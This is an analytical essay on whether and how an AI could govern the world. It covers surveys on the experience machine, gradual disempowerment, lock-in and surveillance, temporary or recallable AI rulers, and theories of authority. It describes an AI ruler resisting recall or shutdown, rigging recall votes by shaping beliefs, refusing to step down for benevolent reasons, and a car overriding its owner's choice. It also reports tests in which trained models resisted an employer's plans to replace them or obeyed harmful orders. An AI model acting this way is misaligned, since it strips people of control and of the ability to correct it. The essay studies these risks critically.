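A ruler might make people happy without giving them good lives. The standard example is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. It can give a person any experience, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and those inside don't know they are in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which people choose whether to enter for the rest of their lives. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

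For decades, many philosophers thought that people's refusal to plug into the experience machine, a hypothetical device that simulates a pleasant life, nearly refuted the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If they were right, a survey finding that an AI's subjects were happy could not show that the AI governed them well.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard questioned this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real life, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is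 real, which psychologists call status quo bias. But only 24 students answered each version, so one answer moved the result by about four percentage points, and he did not test Nozick's original version on them.

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's thought experiment by giving each student in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes one of seven versions. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Weijers then wrote a version meant to minimize such distractions. In it, students decided what was best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and had enjoyed most of his best experiences there, and 55% chose the machine for him.

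His later slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), attribute 16 points of this shift of about 40 to removing irrelevant details, 12 to having participants choose for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality. On these figures, status quo bias was only one of several reasons people originally refused.

The philosopher Basil Smith had objected that anyone leaving De Brigard's machine would also lose the relationships they had there. Weijers examined this with American adults he recruited online. He asked one group about a machine for a single user, and told another that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

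| Scenario | Respondents | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| A stranger who has spent half his time inside (Weijers) | 77 students | 45% |
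| Machine for one person (Weijers, 2018) | 140 adults | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines (Weijers, 2018) | 101 adults | 32% |

The last two results suggest that many people stay in reality to be with other people. An AI ruler that left families and friendships alone would not take that company away. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life know where they are and can log off, unlike the people in Nozick's machine.

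The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman is closer to life under a ruler that only seems to care. The businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life feels exactly like that of a man who really is loved, yet most people think it is worse. In a 2017 study by Rowland, over 90% of respondents said that a stranger choosing between two equally pleasant lives should pick the one in touch with reality, though they had no option to say that the lives were equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people may give such answers because the real life does more good for others.

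These experiments don't settle whether anything besides happiness matters, but they suggest that people tend to favour the life they are used to. If so, people's reluctance today and high approval after 20 years of AI rule would both be weak evidence about whether such rule is good. Even someone who thinks only happiness matters needs to know whether people are really happy, and Sen's example of the widows shows how far a survey can mislead.

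### Institutions that stop needing people

People might also come under AI rule without anyone having built a ruler. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well both because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to educate them, and one that needs an army cannot do too much harm to the families its soldiers come from. They think people easily overlook how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

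AI could end a government's dependence on its citizens by doing their work. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But they still need human police, who can refuse orders, and an AI-run state might not need any. Companies and governments that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that handed control to AI, so the shift could happen even if nobody wanted it.

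The paper describes an AI-run state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, which for a time could appear "highly efficient and even benevolent". Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft the laws and explain them. People might stay rich but have less and less influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic needs. The state as a whole might stop responding to people even though each AI system did its own job faithfully and no single one had seized power or meant any harm.

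One possible reply is that institutions can correct each other. If people lost their jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would shift economic power from citizens to the state.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Workers who expect to retire one day may also support this spending, so the example doesn't show what would happen if nobody worked. But it does suggest votes can protect people with little economic leverage, as long as officials respect election results.

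The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic, though other researchers disagree. AI could also help citizens resist by explaining laws and helping them organise. The argument is more convincing as a warning about incentives than as a forecast, and it applies most to countries whose political institutions are already weak.

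### Giving up decisions for convenience

People could lose control even if institutions kept serving them. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) assumes an AI that always acts in humanity's best interests. Once it made better decisions than people did, anyone who insisted on deciding for herself would have to accept a worse job, diet or partner. People would hand over one decision after another, and might eventually lose the skills they needed to take those decisions back.

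Krook uses self-driving cars to show how reasonable each step could seem. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Such figures could justify a ban on human driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses, for safety's sake, to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. By that point the car is protecting her from her own choice as well as other people from harm.

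The evidence that people lose skills is too weak to support his argument. He cites a survey of 319 office workers about their use of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, but they may have trusted it mainly with easy tasks. In another study, a student said she could no longer spell without autocorrect, which hardly matters while autocorrect is available. Losing the ability to judge a government would matter more, because people would need that ability to decide whether to keep delegating.

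People can also delegate a decision without losing their autonomy. A patient who lets her doctor choose a treatment still controls her own life if she can change doctors. Krook's scenario becomes AI rule only when people can no longer take back control of their decisions. He expects institutions to favour the AI's judgement by then, so anyone who refused it would have to fight those institutions. But laws could protect a right to refuse.

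Krook believes that no reward could make up for losing autonomy. He recalls that defenders of American slavery described slaves as happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, replied that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass showed how badly outsiders can misread other people's feelings, but that doesn't establish Krook's stronger claim that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy.

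Krook also compares AI rule to the conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money, work and daily schedule from 2008 to 2021. He presents it as control in a person's own best interests, but the case better illustrates how hard it can be to tell a guardian's concern from his self-interest. Her supporters doubted that the conservatorship was for her benefit. She was well enough to tour the world during part of it, and the person in charge of her also controlled her fortune.

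### Hidden masters and virtuous machines

An AI could have a guardian's conflict of interest if a company or a general secretly kept the power to give it orders. As with Tegmark's Omega Team, its subjects might mistake a human dictatorship for rule by the machine. They might notice that the AI enforced its rules less strictly against certain people, but the hidden masters could avoid suspicion by giving it no orders until they needed to.

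One possible protection is to give the AI a good character, so that it refuses corrupt orders. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Guillermo Del Pinal, Youngchan Lee and Min Ohn investigated the possible drawbacks of doing so. They wrote ten principles for a virtuous AI, based on Aristotle's ethics, under which it should judge each instruction for itself and keep its self-respect. They wrote another ten for a subordinate AI, based on Aristotle's account of "natural slaves", under which it should obey human authority and leave ultimate aims to humans. A language model criticised and rewrote draft answers using one set or the other, and the researchers trained models on the results.

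The researchers tested the trained models in five ways. They asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements about matters such as power, oversight and self-improvement. They ran 50 role-played conversations in which another AI pressed the model to give up resources or authority, and 30 workplace scenarios in which the model learned that its employer planned to replace or restrict it. They also sent the models 300 harmful requests and put them in ten situations in which an employer ordered something that its own expert had called illegal or unsafe. These are the results for versions of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, including one trained only to be helpful.

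| Test | Virtuous | Subordinate | Helpful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the answer that the researchers count as risky | 49.7% | 29.1% | 49.8% |
| Held on to resources or authority under pressure (scale of 1 to 10) | 5.95 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
| Acted against the employer's decision about it | 51.2% | 29.3% | 54.3% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 9.3% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Carried out the employer's harmful order | 8.5% | 63.0% | 17.5% |

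The subordinate model was easier to correct but much easier to misuse. The researchers emphasise this trade-off, which matters because hidden masters would find an obedient AI far more useful. But virtue gave only partial protection. In one scenario, the virtuous model authorised a drug company's shipment in 48% of its attempts, and the subordinate one in 85%, even though the company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might suffer a serious reaction.

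The results support the trade-off more firmly than the paper's title. In the workplace scenarios, training for obedience reduced opposition to the employer, but the virtuous model also opposed its employer slightly less often than the model trained only to be helpful. The evidence against virtue was stronger in a smaller model, Mistral-7B, which gave risky answers 32% of the time after ordinary safety training. Further training for virtue raised this to 53%, and further training for obedience lowered it to 15%.

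The scoring also counts some harmless behaviour as risky, so even a conscientious civil servant might score badly. It counts a model as acting against a decision if the model politely asks its employer to reconsider, and it counts wanting to be more creative as a risky answer.

Del Pinal and his co-authors mostly compared two opposite characters, and they call for work on others. An AI could in principle refuse harmful orders but accept being switched off. For an ordinary AI, this combination would offer much of the benefit of both characters. An AI ruler could not have it, because people cannot remove such a ruler. Del Pinal and his co-authors add that their scores don't measure an AI's ultimate goals. They think very capable virtuous AIs might choose to let humans flourish, but the choice would no longer be entirely up to humans.

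### What tests can show about a ruler

Tests like these are good at finding faults. A model that carries out 63% of harmful orders is clearly unfit to govern, and the comparison shows which kind of training made it worse. A good result is harder to interpret. A benevolent AI and one with a narrow goal might answer every question the same way, because none of the tests puts their aims in conflict.

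Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a future model refused all of the 2,460 harmful orders that each Qwen model received. If those trials were independent and typical of real use, we could be 95% confident that its true failure rate was below about one in 820. A world ruler that made a million similar decisions a day could still cause harm up to about 1,200 times a day. The true rate could be even higher, because the trials repeated only ten situations and a ruler would face many that nobody had tested.

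The largest gap is between an AI that handles a fictional company's email and one that governs the world. Such a ruler might have to decide how to respond to a revolt by a billion people, knowing that nobody could punish it. Researchers could simulate this, but the AI might not believe the simulation, or might behave differently once its power was real. They could not test it with real unchecked power either, because any power they could take back if it behaved badly would not be unchecked.

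Human rulers present a milder version of this problem. The historian Tacitus wrote that everyone would have thought the Roman emperor Galba fit to rule if he had never ruled. The Romans discovered their mistake within months, and Galba's own guards killed him.

People could learn more by giving an AI authority in stages, perhaps over a power grid and later over the inspection of weapons, while keeping the ability to dismiss it. Years of good conduct in real situations would be better evidence than any laboratory test. But because people could still dismiss the AI during those years, its record would not show how it would behave once they no longer could.

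## Permanent, temporary and limited rule

Nobody can test in advance how an AI would use power it cannot lose, so it matters greatly whether its rule could end. Human tyrannies end, or at least soften, but mostly for reasons that would not apply to an AI.

### Why human tyrannies end

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst regimes of the twentieth century in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and fell to foreign armies, without facing serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev then released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in both countries because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because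 it had proved unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

An AI would not age, and it could keep copies of itself in many places, so it might never have a successor. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but most dictators lose power to their own colleagues first. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) distinguishes between threats from the masses and threats from the elites who share power with the dictator. By his count, insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and popular uprisings removed only about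 a tenth. An AI whose generals, police and soldiers were other AIs with the same goals would face neither disloyal colleagues nor troops who refused to shoot protesters.

Foreign countries can invade a tyranny, and they can also make its leaders doubt it. Soviet officials who travelled could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and Caplan thinks this did much to destroy their faith in the system. A regime can cut itself off, as Albania did, but then it falls behind its rivals. A world government could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals.

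Tyrants also make mistakes because people are afraid to bring them bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI's better information might have prevented a famine like Mao's, but it would also remove one of the ways bad rulers fall.

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and the great political danger is movement towards world government. An AI ruler would bring both. He also estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000.

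| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, which parents control | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply that Caplan saw at most a 20% chance of the number of countries falling to one, since a quarter of anything higher would exceed his overall 5%. They are one economist's guesses, and he acknowledges that there is little history to go on, because the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc is really a single case. They also concern totalitarian government, so they do not apply to an AI that only kept the peace. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied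 that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger was what it might become once no free country remained outside it.

### How long an AI could keep its goals

A state of affairs is locked in if it cannot change for a very long time. In Finnveden and colleagues' more exact definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. On this definition, people could be locked in even if they still had the power to change course, provided they would predictably never use it.

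Rulers have long wanted lock-in. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten and tried to erase the others' names, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a human would make lock-in achievable, even if the AI was not superintelligent. Lock-in would require the ruler's goals to survive as information, the AI systems serving the ruler to keep pursuing those goals, and nobody else to be strong enough to interfere.

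Preserving the information is the easiest part. Written laws leave out much of what their writers meant, but an AI ruler could store an entire mind that understood its goals and consult it about new cases. It could protect the data by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy of a bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. If the ruler keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of an error falls to about one in 3,400. With five copies, it falls to about one in 100,000. This only works if the copies fail independently, so the ruler would spread them around the world.

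Keeping an AI's motives constant is harder, because a ruler has to learn and learning might change what it wants. The paper suggests regularly resetting AI systems to an earlier state that has passed tests, and referring important decisions to several fresh copies that hear the evidence in different orders. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a very cautious ruler could keep every AI away from it, or even halt philosophy and technology.

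These methods would suppress moral progress along with corruption, as the paper acknowledges. A ruler locked into the prevailing opinions of 1800 would have kept denying women the vote and treated every argument for women's suffrage as a fault to correct. Even a ruler that was benevolent by today's standards could therefore do great harm if its values never changed.

To prevent interference, the ruler might watch everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors note that hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, giving every person a full-time AI watcher would cost about $88,000 per person per year, for a total of six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen six-fold to 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the cost would fall to $140 per person per year, the cost of Bostrom's surveillance scheme,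 in 11 to 36 years. Finnveden and his co-authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the ruler would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

They are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to stagnate. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that one could last for a trillion years. They claim only that such stability is possible, not that it is likely. They assume that somebody has learned to give AI the intended goals and that most of the world's economic and military power supports the project. They also admit that they cannot rule out every way an AI's motives might drift.

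Other people who worry about lock-in have had doubts about the argument. Holden Karnofsky relied on it in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called it one of the weakest parts of the series and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled part of that gap, but it expresses uncertainty about cybersecurity. Identical copies could protect a ruler from an earthquake, but one hacker might compromise them all because they share the same flaws.

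If lock-in is possible, a bad ruler would be far worse than any past tyrant. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, calls permanent rule of this kind an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests it could be as bad as extinction or worse. But the methods that could lock in a bad ruler could also protect basic rights or free elections. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might be good to have institutions that only a few approved processes, such as a vote, could change. Several proposals try to get the security of AI rule while keeping a similar process for ending it.

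### Goertzel's nanny

Goertzel chose the name "AI nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), the AI is about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It has access to worldwide surveillance systems and controls a huge force of robots. Its goals are to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent the development of any technology that would threaten its ability to do so. It has strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It must also listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. It must give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

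The AI nanny would prevent more disasters than a ban on war alone, and people would have something like a veto over it. But the nanny would judge what most people would oppose, and the veto would not protect a small religious group that it wanted to suppress. The nanny could also become a full ruler without breaking its instructions. Almost any technology that helped people remove it would threaten its work, so its instructions would require it to prevent that technology.

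Even if the nanny kept its promise to leave, AI rule would continue, because the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. If people still did not know how to create a safe superintelligence after 200 years, Goertzel suggests they could restart the nanny for a couple of hundred more. He also considers what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw in the plan shortly after the nanny took power, when nobody could undo the mistake, and answers "Oops". He claims only that the plan may be better than leaving technology uncontrolled, not that it is safe, and he compares the nanny to government, which he also finds odious but necessary.

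### A guard with two prohibitions

An AI ruler with narrower powers might enforce only bans on war and rival AIs. It would protect people from nuclear war and from a second AI that tried to seize power, but not from engineered plagues or their own governments. Voters could still dismiss those governments, and countries would keep making their own laws.

Such a guard might also be easier to build than a nanny. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an AI preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction would only need to stop flagrant cases while interfering with very little ordinary activity. It would not have to decide every borderline case exactly as its creators would.

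The ban on rivals is the part most likely to expand. Suppose the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI halves in cost every year. A guard that began by inspecting only machines worth $1 billion would have to inspect machines worth $1 million ten years later, and home computers ten years after that. It would also have to decide whether an AI that ran a country's hospitals or its central bank was becoming a rival. People might accept this because a hostile AI could start a catastrophe. But the ban would also protect the guard from rival AIs, which might be the only things able to remove it, so people would have reason to wonder whether each new inspection was meant to protect them or the guard.

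### A fixed end date

If an AI's rule had an end date, people would eventually regain every power, and until then the AI could provide as much security as any other ruler. In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they stepped down. But the historian Livy describes a board of ten men who held supreme power in 450 BC and refused to leave when their term ended. They gave up power after the soldiers and common people left the city in protest. An AI that needed neither soldiers nor workers could ignore such a protest.

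Powerful governments sometimes give up control on time even when nobody could force them to. The United States handed the Panama Canal to Panama on the last day of 1999, as it had promised in a 1977 treaty, although Panama had no army. One reason to keep the promise was that other countries would have trusted the United States less if it had broken the treaty. An AI that ruled the whole world would not have that reason, because it would not need any other government's trust.

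Even a sincere end date can lead to war before it arrives. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize over four periods, B is about to become much weaker than A and can expect 1.6 from attacking immediately. A permanent enforcer of equal shares would give B 2.0. If the enforcer left after two periods, B would get 0.5 in each of those, but A would then have to give it only 0.1 per period, for a total of 1.2. B would therefore do better to attack before the enforcer took power. If the enforcer stayed for three periods, B would get 1.6, the same as from attacking.

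Temporary AI rule is therefore most useful if people can remove the danger while the AI is in charge, by dismantling weapons, settling borders or learning to inspect one another's laboratories. For this purpose, it would be better for the AI to leave when the danger is over than on a fixed date. But somebody would have to judge when the danger was over, and if that was the AI, it could always find a reason to stay.

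### A power of recall

People might instead keep the power to dismiss the AI. Strictly speaking, it would then not be an AI ruler, and its subjects would keep the ultimate control that republican theorists consider essential to freedom. How much security remained would depend on who could use this power. If any single government could dismiss the AI, an aggressor would do so and then invade its neighbour. If every government had to agree, one country that the AI favoured could keep it in office forever. Requiring a large majority of countries, or of the world's voters, would be more sensible.

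People could recall a ruling AI without leaving the world unprotected by replacing it with another AI, or with a human authority that took over its sensors and weapons. However, the new authority would have as much force as the old one, and the old one would have to let it form. An AI with orders to prevent rivals might be unable to tell a lawful succession from a coup.

People's power to replace the AI could also remain in law after it had stopped working in practice. Finnveden et al. describe a system that aims to stay in power, obey a population and avoid interfering with people's beliefs. If new technology would lead the people to want a replacement, the system must give up one of these aims. An AI that chose to interfere with people's beliefs could hold a recall vote every year and always win.

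### Why a promise to leave is hard to trust

If people can remove an AI ruler, they can also bring back the danger it was guarding against, but if they cannot, they must rely on its goodwill to keep its promise to leave. End dates, conditions and recall votes all face this difficulty.

The power to recall a ruling AI would not bring back the dangers it had ended unless people used that power. A few leaders or a false alarm could start a nuclear war, whereas recall could require the consent of billions of people over several years. AI rule with this kind of recall would still protect the world from disasters that only a few people wanted, but not from a large majority that misjudged the danger. Recall would also be of little use if the AI controlled what that majority believed.

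An irremovable AI's promise might also be more credible than a human ruler's. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI designed to enforce a compromise between them, which would solve the kind of commitment problem that Fearon described. If people could check an AI's goals before giving it power, they could make giving up power one of them, and lock it in with the same methods that could lock in a desire to rule. They would have to get this right the first time, because an AI that did not want to leave could prevent them from correcting it.

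Benevolence could make the AI's promise to step down less reliable. Suppose that on its last day in power, the AI expects its departure to cause a war that would kill a billion people. If it cares only about people's welfare, it will stay. It would leave only if it also cared about keeping its word or about people governing themselves, even badly. People who want a temporary ruler would therefore need an AI that is willing to let them make terrible mistakes.

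### Handing power back

In 2026, people who expected AI systems to take over important decisions began to discuss how humans might get those decisions back. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026) lists reversibility as one way these transfers differ. It also cites the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that people should hand over to AIs little more capable than the job requires, because these are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Such AIs would also be easier to remove.

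Cleo Nardo's *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) gives several reasons why AIs might return power voluntarily. They might decide that the transfer was a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it. They might finish a limited task, such as ending the most urgent dangers and preventing coups. They might be unable to do more without becoming too capable to make themselves trustworthy. They might discover that their own values had gone wrong but still be honest enough to return control. Nardo thinks a voluntary return is likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. These reasons make a voluntary return more plausible, but none of them gives people the power to insist on it, because they all depend on what the AIs choose to do.

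A reader who commented on Nardo's essay objected that keeping the institutions would not be enough, because they could lose the ability to govern while still formally existing. People who only review an AI's proposals don't practise producing solutions, even though they learned to judge difficult work by doing similar work themselves. Their reviews might sound competent long after they had lost the ability to take over, and the loss would stay hidden as long as the AI performed well.

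Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the AI might not have caused the whole decline. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* warns of a similar problem in hospitals that use AI to sort alarms. If the system fails and staff have not kept up their manual skills, they will be slow when patients need them most. The essay recommends designing and testing ways for people to take over from such systems.

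Governments could hold similar drills, with officials running a power grid or negotiating a border dispute for a month without AI. The drills would be much easier under a guard than under a nanny. A guard's subjects would still run their own courts, budgets and police, and would mainly have to relearn defence and arms control. After 200 years under a nanny that managed the supply of food, housing and medicine, nobody alive would have done this without it.

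## Who could authorise an AI to govern

It is not obvious that anybody has the right to hand power to an AI. Colossus rules because it controls the missiles. A robber with a gun has the same kind of power over a shopkeeper, who has good reason to open the till but no duty to. Governments claim a right to rule, meaning that their subjects ought to obey them and that they do their subjects no wrong by ruling. An AI might acquire such a right through its better judgement or through people's consent, but philosophers have found difficulties with both.

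An AI guard could do some of its work without any right to rule. A passer-by needs no office to knock the gun out of a murderer's hand, and an AI could stop a missile heading for a city on the same grounds. But a guard would also have to settle borders, forbid rival AIs and inspect laboratories. It would then be giving orders to people who had done nothing wrong, and they could fairly ask why they should obey.

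### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what they promised each other. Her ruling then replaces those reasons, because there would be no point in asking her if the loser went on weighing the merits of the case as though she had never ruled.

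Under Raz's test, one party normally has authority over a person if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by trying to obey the party's orders than by acting on his own judgement. An authority can pass this test by knowing more than its subjects or by coordinating them. For example, a government can coordinate drivers by telling them which side of the road to use, which takes no special wisdom.

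An AI that prevented war would do well on this test. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, each does better under an enforced peace than in a war, and neither can secure that peace by acting on its own judgement. An enforcer would help both states act on reasons they already have, even if it knew no more than they did.

The same test limits what the AI may decide. Raz thought that authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject, so an expert pharmacologist may owe the government no obedience about the safety of drugs. A superintelligence would know more about drugs than she does, so she would lose that exemption. Raz also set a limit that does not depend on expertise. On some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. An AI might be better than a woman at predicting which husband would make her happy,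 but few people would conclude that she has a duty to marry the man it picks. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of AI rule is about how much of politics is like marriage in this respect.

Raz also argued in a 2006 essay that people must be able to form a reliable belief that an authority meets these conditions. Tegmark's protector god would fail this requirement because its subjects don't know it exists. An AI that ruled openly could meet it only if people could judge the AI by some means it did not control.

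The theory gives people little protection once an AI has power. Raz compared errors of judgement to errors in adding up a long column of numbers. Some are obvious at a glance, as when the column contains a single decimal fraction and the total is a whole number. Others put the total out by thousands, but nobody can find them without doing the sum again. He left open whether people must obey an order that is obviously mistaken. Even if they need not obey it, an AI's worst mistakes might be ones that only another superintelligence could find. The AI would lose its authority on any subject where its judgement became worse than people's own, but it would keep its power, and people might not notice that its authority had lapsed.

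### Why knowing better may not be enough

David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, thinks that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he examines the case for government by the wise, which he calls epistocracy. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better which these are. But he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that those people may therefore give orders. For example, a dinner guest who is a doctor may be right about everything her host should eat, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to take away his food.

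Raz's defenders can answer that dinner is one of the matters people should decide for themselves. The doctor seems to have more authority at the scene of a car crash, where bystanders ought to do as she says. Estlund describes a similar case, in which a flight attendant directs the passengers after a plane crash and one refuses to help the injured. Estlund thinks the attendant still has authority over him, because it would be wrong of him not to accept it.

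A supporter of AI rule could use this against Estlund. If an AI could reliably prevent a nuclear war, perhaps refusing to obey it would be wrong, and so would not free people from its authority. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people in the AI industry already believe that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control will be irrational or even unethical. But the attendant's authority ends with the rescue, which will be over in an hour. The nuclear danger has lasted for 80 years, leaving plenty of time to discuss alternatives, and an AI ruler's authority would not end when the danger did.

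Estlund himself holds that nobody may rule others without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Government by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Someone can always suspect, for example, that the educated share the prejudices of their class. An AI would face a similar problem. Nobody could dispute that a superintelligence was better at mathematics than any human, but that is poor evidence that it knows how much liberty people should give up for safety. A company would also have chosen what the AI learned to value, so people could suspect the company of prejudice, as they do the educated.

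Some people would object to an AI ruler however well it performed. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis in November 2026 and said that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". It is hard to say whether Estlund should count this as a reasonable point of view. If he does, no AI could ever satisfy his requirement, but otherwise he excludes a belief that many thoughtful people hold.

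Estlund's position is also harder to defend when the difference in competence is very large. He thinks democracies have authority partly because they tend to make better decisions than a coin toss would, so the quality of decisions matters in his theory. If elected governments were more likely than not to blunder into nuclear war within a century and an AI was almost certain not to, people would have a strong reason to accept the AI's rule, but that would not entitle anyone to impose it on them.

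### Consent, and people who are not yet born

If most people voted for an AI ruler in a worldwide referendum, they would be giving consent that they could not later withdraw. In *On Liberty*, Mill objected to people selling themselves into slavery for this reason, although he defended their right to make choices that harm only themselves. He argued that society usually respects a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, but a person who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty. Mill thought that nobody can claim a right to be "free not to be free". He added that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement, except where only money is at stake.

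Mill's argument applies fully to an AI that directs work and family life. It is weaker against an AI that acts only as a guard, because its subjects would give up one decision and keep most of the rest, though they still could not withdraw. Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill even about slavery, writing in 1974 that a free system would let a person sell himself into it. But on Nozick's view a person could sell only himself, whereas the majority in a referendum would also give away the liberty of everyone who voted no.

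Large majorities have approved unlimited rule before. In November 1852, French voters made Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte emperor by about 7.8 million votes to 250,000. He had seized power in a coup the year before and censored the press, so the vote was hardly free. His reign ended in 1870, when the Prussians captured him in battle and a crowd in Paris proclaimed a republic. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it and give voters another chance to choose.

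Even a unanimous and well-informed vote would leave out people who were not yet born. About 130 million people are born each year, so in a little over 60 years more people would have been born under the AI than were alive to vote on it. John Locke, who based political authority on consent, held that a father's agreement cannot bind his children. But he also thought that anyone who lives in a government's territory tacitly consents to obey it. In 1748 David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to obey the captain, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. A peasant in Hume's time could at least imagine moving to another country, but if an AI ruled the whole world, its subjects could not leave its territory.

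In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when it was made would be dead by then. Madison replied that the living often act for the benefit of their descendants and may fairly ask them to share the burden, for example by repaying a debt incurred to repel a conquest.

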